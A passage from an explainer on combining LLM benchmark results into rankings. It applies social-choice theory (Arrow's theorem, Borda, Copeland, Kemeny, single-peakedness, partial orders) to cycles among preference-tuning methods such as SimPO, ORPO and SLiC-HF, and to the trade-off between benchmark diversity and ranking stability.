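| KTO | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

ORPO now beats SLiC-HF, though neither method's scores have changed. This happens because both newcomers rank between ORPO and SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2, pushing SLiC-HF from second place to fourth on that benchmark.

Arrow's condition, strictly stated, compares different rankings of a fixed set of candidates, but people often confuse it with a condition about adding or removing candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces some of the confusion to Arrow's own illustration, in which a candidate dies after the vote. Average rank violates the strict version too. If IPO and KTO had come last on every benchmark, and the order of SLiC-HF and ORPO had stayed the same on each, SLiC-HF would have won by 4 to 5.

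These reversals are easy to find in other data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, searched for them in HELM, treating accuracy, running time and answer length as three voters. On questions about world history, they ranked 15 models and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had beaten before. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. An author who reports average ranks can therefore change the order of two older methods by choosing which others to include.

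### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

Three well-known voting rules treat a cycle differently. An example from *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows the difference clearly. Nine tasks each rank three models. Four tasks rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A therefore beats B by 6 tasks to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

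The Borda rule gives a model one point for each rival below it on each task. A gets 6 + 4 = 10 points, B gets 3 + 7 = 10 and C gets 5 + 2 = 7, so A and B tie. This rule always produces the same order as average rank and as mean win rate over rivals, which many leaderboards use.

Copeland's rule counts majority victories minus majority defeats. Each model has one of each here, so all three tie.

Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. The order A, B, C contradicts the three tasks that put B above A, the two that put C above B and the five that put C above A, which makes 10 contradictions. The order B, C, A has 12; C, A, B has 14; and the remaining three orders have 13, 15 and 17. The rule therefore picks A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, the one that puts C above A.

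In the SimPO cycle, every majority is 2 to 1, so there is no narrowest one to overrule. Copeland's rule again gives a three-way tie, and Kemeny's rule gives a tie between three orders with four contradictions each. Borda's rule breaks the tie in favour of ORPO when KTO is included, but only because of where the benchmarks rank KTO.

None of the three rules satisfies independence. In the nine-task example, C beats A when they are the only models, but with B present Kemeny's rule puts A first and C last. Zhang and Hardt add a fourth model that ranks directly behind B on every task. B gains nine Borda points and A only six, so B now wins by 19 to 16. (The paper mistakenly gives A 17, but the order is the same.) Researchers who list a slightly weaker variant of their own method can improve the method's average rank relative to its rivals in the same way.

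In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language-understanding tasks. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an added system changed the order of those already ranked. Besides Borda and Copeland, they tested plurality, which counts first places; Dowdall, which gives one point for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on; and minimax, which ranks systems by their worst defeat.

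| Rule | Changes of order, GLUE | Changes of order, SuperGLUE | Ties, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

Under the mean score, other systems never change the order of two systems, because each system's average depends only on its own scores. Minimax looks stable partly because it ties so many of the 30 systems on GLUE. Among the voting rules that still separate most of the systems, Copeland's is the most stable. On SuperGLUE, Copeland, plurality and Dowdall all gave a different winner from the mean score, and on GLUE, changing the rule raised the human baseline by as many as 13 places.

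Rofin and colleagues left out Kemeny's rule because finding its winner is NP-hard, meaning that known exact algorithms become impractically slow as the number of candidates grows. This matters little for comparing preference-tuning methods, because nine methods have only 362,880 possible orders and a laptop can check them all.

Borda is relatively hard to rig, although adding an irrelevant model can change how it ranks the others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares four ways of combining tasks by how many tasks a developer would have to train specifically for to take first place. It finds that, for almost all models, mean win rate, which is equivalent to Borda, is at least as hard to rig as each of the other three.

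### Estimating one true order

Which rule makes sense depends on what the combined ranking is for. One possible aim is to discover a true order of the methods, which every benchmark measures with some error. Condorcet thought of voting this way, supposing that voters are trying to identify the best decision and sometimes make mistakes.

Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked out what this implies for rankings. Suppose that each benchmark puts each pair of methods in the true order with probability $p$, greater than one half, and that all the errors are independent. If a proposed order contradicts $d$ of the $N$ individual comparisons, the probability of the observed results under that order is proportional to

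$$p^{\,N-d}\,(1-p)^{\,d}$$

This gets larger as $d$ gets smaller, so the most likely order is the one with the fewest contradictions, which is Kemeny's. In the nine-task example, the order A, B, C has 10 contradictions and the order B, C, A has 12. With $p = 0.7$, the results are $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4, times as likely under the first order as under the second.

Young corrected Condorcet by showing that the most likely ranking does not always start with the candidate most likely to be best, and that Borda sometimes identifies that candidate more accurately. If all six orders are equally plausible beforehand, A is 3.9 times as likely as B to be the best of the three models when $p$ is 0.7, but only 1.1 times as likely when $p$ is 0.55, which is close to Borda's tie. When the benchmarks are barely more accurate than coin tosses, the Borda totals therefore contain most of the usable information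 about which model is best.

There is some evidence that combining rankings helps in practice. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models ranked one another's answers, and the combined rankings matched human rankings better than individual models' judgments did. Kemeny's rule gave the closest and most stable match.

But the likelihood argument assumes that all comparisons are equally reliable, and those in the SimPO cycle are far from it. ORPO leads SLiC-HF by roughly 2.8 standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 but trails by about 0.4 on Arena-Hard and by a tenth of a grade on MT-Bench. If all three benchmarks measure the same quality, one clear result outweighs two near-ties, and ORPO is probably the better method. A majority vote favors SLiC-HF because it counts every lead equally. For this first aim, a researcher with access to the scores and their errors should use them.

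### Weighing benchmarks that value different things

The other aim is to choose a method when the benchmarks measure qualities that conflict. With Llama-3-Base, SimPO beats ORPO on AlpacaEval 2 and loses on the maths test GSM8K, both by wide margins. Neither result is a mistake about a true overall order, so it would be wrong to use a third benchmark to overrule one of them as an error.

Counting votes implicitly weights each skill by the number of benchmarks that test it. SimPO wins the vote with two chat benchmarks and one maths test, but ORPO would win with two maths tests and one chat benchmark. Rofin and colleagues partly address this by grouping similar tasks and giving each group the same total weight. Somebody still has to decide which tasks belong together and whether maths should matter as much as chat. Those decisions depend on what the model is for, so more prompts or training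 runs will not settle them.

Users' preferences can conflict, just as benchmarks can. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that leaderboards built on the Bradley-Terry model assume that a system's chance of winning doesn't depend on who the user is. Suppose 60% of users want detailed answers and 40% want brief ones. The top three systems may then all write at length, leaving users who want brief answers with no suitable option among them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues for replacing the single ranking with a small portfolio, which keeps opposing preferences visible. For preference tuning, the equivalent would be to recommend one method for chat and another for maths.

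A table may mix both kinds of disagreement. More data could settle the order of IPO and SLiC-HF on Arena-Hard, but choosing between SimPO and ORPO depends on one's priorities. A single voting rule applied to the whole table treats both disagreements alike.

### Benchmarks with the same judge

Condorcet's argument for majority voting depends on independent errors. If three benchmarks each rank 70% of pairs of methods correctly and err independently, their majority ranks about 78% correctly, and with enough such benchmarks the majority would almost always be correct.

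A shared judge limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. Suppose the judge tends to favour the worse method on one pair in five. Each benchmark is right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority of three is then right about 76% of the time. With more and more benchmarks, the majority's accuracy levels off at about 80%, because on the fifth of pairs where the judge favours the worse method, adding benchmarks makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

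Two benchmarks that always err together are even worse in a vote of three, because their shared ranking always wins regardless of the third.

In the SimPO table, all three ballots come from closely related GPT-4 judges, and counting MT-Bench twice, once for each of its two judges, would give their shared preferences even more weight. A researcher could give benchmarks with the same judge one combined vote, but that would give them too little weight if their prompts test different things. Replacing one of the judges would be better, provided the new one does not have the same biases.

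### Averaging the scores

Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, so the simplest way to avoid it is to average the scores. The order of two methods then depends only on their own scores, and adding another method cannot reverse it. However, averaging requires a common scale. The raw totals on the three benchmarks are 29.0 for ORPO, 26.5 for IPO and 25.6 for SLiC-HF. If MT-Bench's grades ran to 100 instead of 10, the totals would be 94.7, 91.3 and 92.2, and the change of units alone would put SLiC-HF ahead of IPO.

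If scores are added in their original units, MT-Bench has almost no influence on the total, because the nine methods in Mistral-Base span 11.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 11.0 on Arena-Hard and only 0.7 on MT-Bench. The usual remedy is to standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation across methods. But both numbers depend on which methods are in the table. ORPO's total is 0.59 higher than SLiC-HF's when scores are standardised over all nine methods, but 0.34 lower when they are standardised over only the three in the cycle. The order of two methods therefore depends again on which other methods are included.

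Fixed reference points would avoid this. For example, a researcher could set the SFT model's score to 0 and a chosen strong model's score to 1 on every benchmark. The order of two methods would then depend on these reference models, but not on the other methods being compared. Zhang and Hardt also point out that improvements may be much easier to achieve on some tasks than on others, so an average rewards work on the easy ones. Rofin and colleagues question whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another.

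Voting rules also become less reliable when benchmarks barely separate the candidates. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), a case study of a financial language task, found no cycles. Once it excluded metrics that could not distinguish the models properly, Borda, a Bradley-Terry fit and a third voting rule all gave the same ranking. It recommends checking the metrics before concluding that the voting rules really disagree. Applying that check to the SimPO cycle would raise doubts about MT-Bench first. Without MT-Bench, only two benchmarks remain, and two rankings can produce ties but not a cycle.

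### Rankings with a common structure

Another way out is to drop the requirement that a rule handle every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this requirement is unreasonable for benchmarks because their results follow patterns.

The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the methods can be arranged along a line so that each benchmark has one peak and ranks methods lower the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose methods differ only in the length of their answers, and one benchmark ranks short answers highest, another medium ones and a third long ones. Their rankings conflict, but they are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, pairwise majority always gives a proper ranking. In this example, it puts the method with medium answers first. So a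 disagreement purely about length, however severe, cannot create a cycle if each benchmark's ranking peaks at one length.

With three methods, the middle one on the line can never come last. In the SimPO cycle, each method comes last on one benchmark, so no ordering of the methods along a line fits all the benchmarks. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same observation about Condorcet's original paradox.

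Gordienko and colleagues tested how often HELM's results have this structure, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 41% of the 3,486 combinations. The share was 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy, but only 33% when running time or answer length was included. The structure is most reliable where there is least conflict to resolve, since the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the model's text to the right answer and so act almost as one voter.

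Pairwise majority often produces a consistent ranking even when the structural conditions fail. With one accuracy metric and the two efficiency metrics, only 40% of the individual sets of rankings were single-peaked, but pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 81%. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend testing the majority result directly when the conditions fail. If it contains a cycle, they look for a candidate that beats all the others, and failing that, for the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. Of 80 data sets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, 40 had a full ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

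The procedure gives a sensible ranking for Mistral-Base, with SimPO first, R-DPO second and DPO third. ORPO, IPO and SLiC-HF tie for fourth, followed by KTO, CPO and RRHF. (Using the conflicting scores in the paper's appendix would only swap CPO and RRHF.) The cycle affects the middle of the table, so it doesn't change which method to choose.

### Leaving small gaps undecided

A full ranking orders every pair of methods, including pairs that the data cannot separate. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that, once uncertainty is taken into account, the evidence often does not show which of two neighbouring entries on a public leaderboard for AI agents is better. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others open.

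One possible rule ranks A above B if A leads by at least two standard errors on at least one benchmark and B does not lead by that much on any. Among the three methods in the cycle, ORPO has such a lead over both IPO and SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2. The gap between IPO and SLiC-HF on that benchmark is less than two standard errors, and neither Arena-Hard nor MT-Bench gives good grounds for separating any of the three. The rule therefore puts ORPO first and leaves the order of IPO and SLiC-HF open, which removes the cycle. Weighing the size of each lead gives the same result.

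Partial orders also have drawbacks. "No clear difference" does not carry over from pair to pair. If only gaps of at least three points count, methods scoring 20%, 22% and 24% do not clearly differ from their neighbours, but the third clearly beats the first, so a reader cannot group them into neat tiers. The rule also gives every benchmark a veto, since a single clear result in the opposite direction leaves a pair undecided. With many conflicting benchmarks, most pairs stay undecided. Vetoes are hard to avoid because, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved, if ties need not carry over but Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which each member of some group of voters can block any strict preference.

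The rule can still produce a cycle if A clearly beats B on one benchmark, B clearly beats C on another, C clearly beats A on a third, and every other gap is small. But each link in that cycle would rest on a clear result, so it would be much harder to dismiss as noise than the cycle in the SimPO table.

### Diversity against stability

Adding more varied benchmarks gives a fuller picture of each method but makes the combined ranking more fragile. Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off on 18 existing collections of tasks. They scored diversity from 0, when all the tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are no more alike than random rankings. They measured sensitivity as how far the combined ranking can move through changes that should not matter.

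For the seven collections that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This pulls the models' scores on the task closer together without changing their expected order. A search algorithm chose how much noise to add to each task to disturb the combined ranking as much as possible. On SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13, the added noise could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, which has a diversity of 0.82, it could reverse 54%. Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96.

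For the eleven collections that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and let an algorithm choose which of the others to add. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61. But on more than half of these collections, the additions could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

These are worst cases, since the algorithm could randomise nearly all of a task's labels. When it had to leave at least half of each task's labels intact, it could still reverse 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM. The trade-off is also partly built into the measures, because shrinking the gaps on a task has the same effect as giving it less weight, and weights cannot matter if all the tasks agree. The more informative result is that no existing collection did much better than a simple mixture of identical and random tasks.

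Two setups from the SimPO table show the same trade-off with two benchmarks. In Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard put the top four methods in the same order, so any weighted average does too, and the second benchmark adds little about those four. In Mistral-Instruct, the two benchmarks order DPO and CPO differently, and DPO has the higher average only if AlpacaEval 2 gets more than 68% of the weight.
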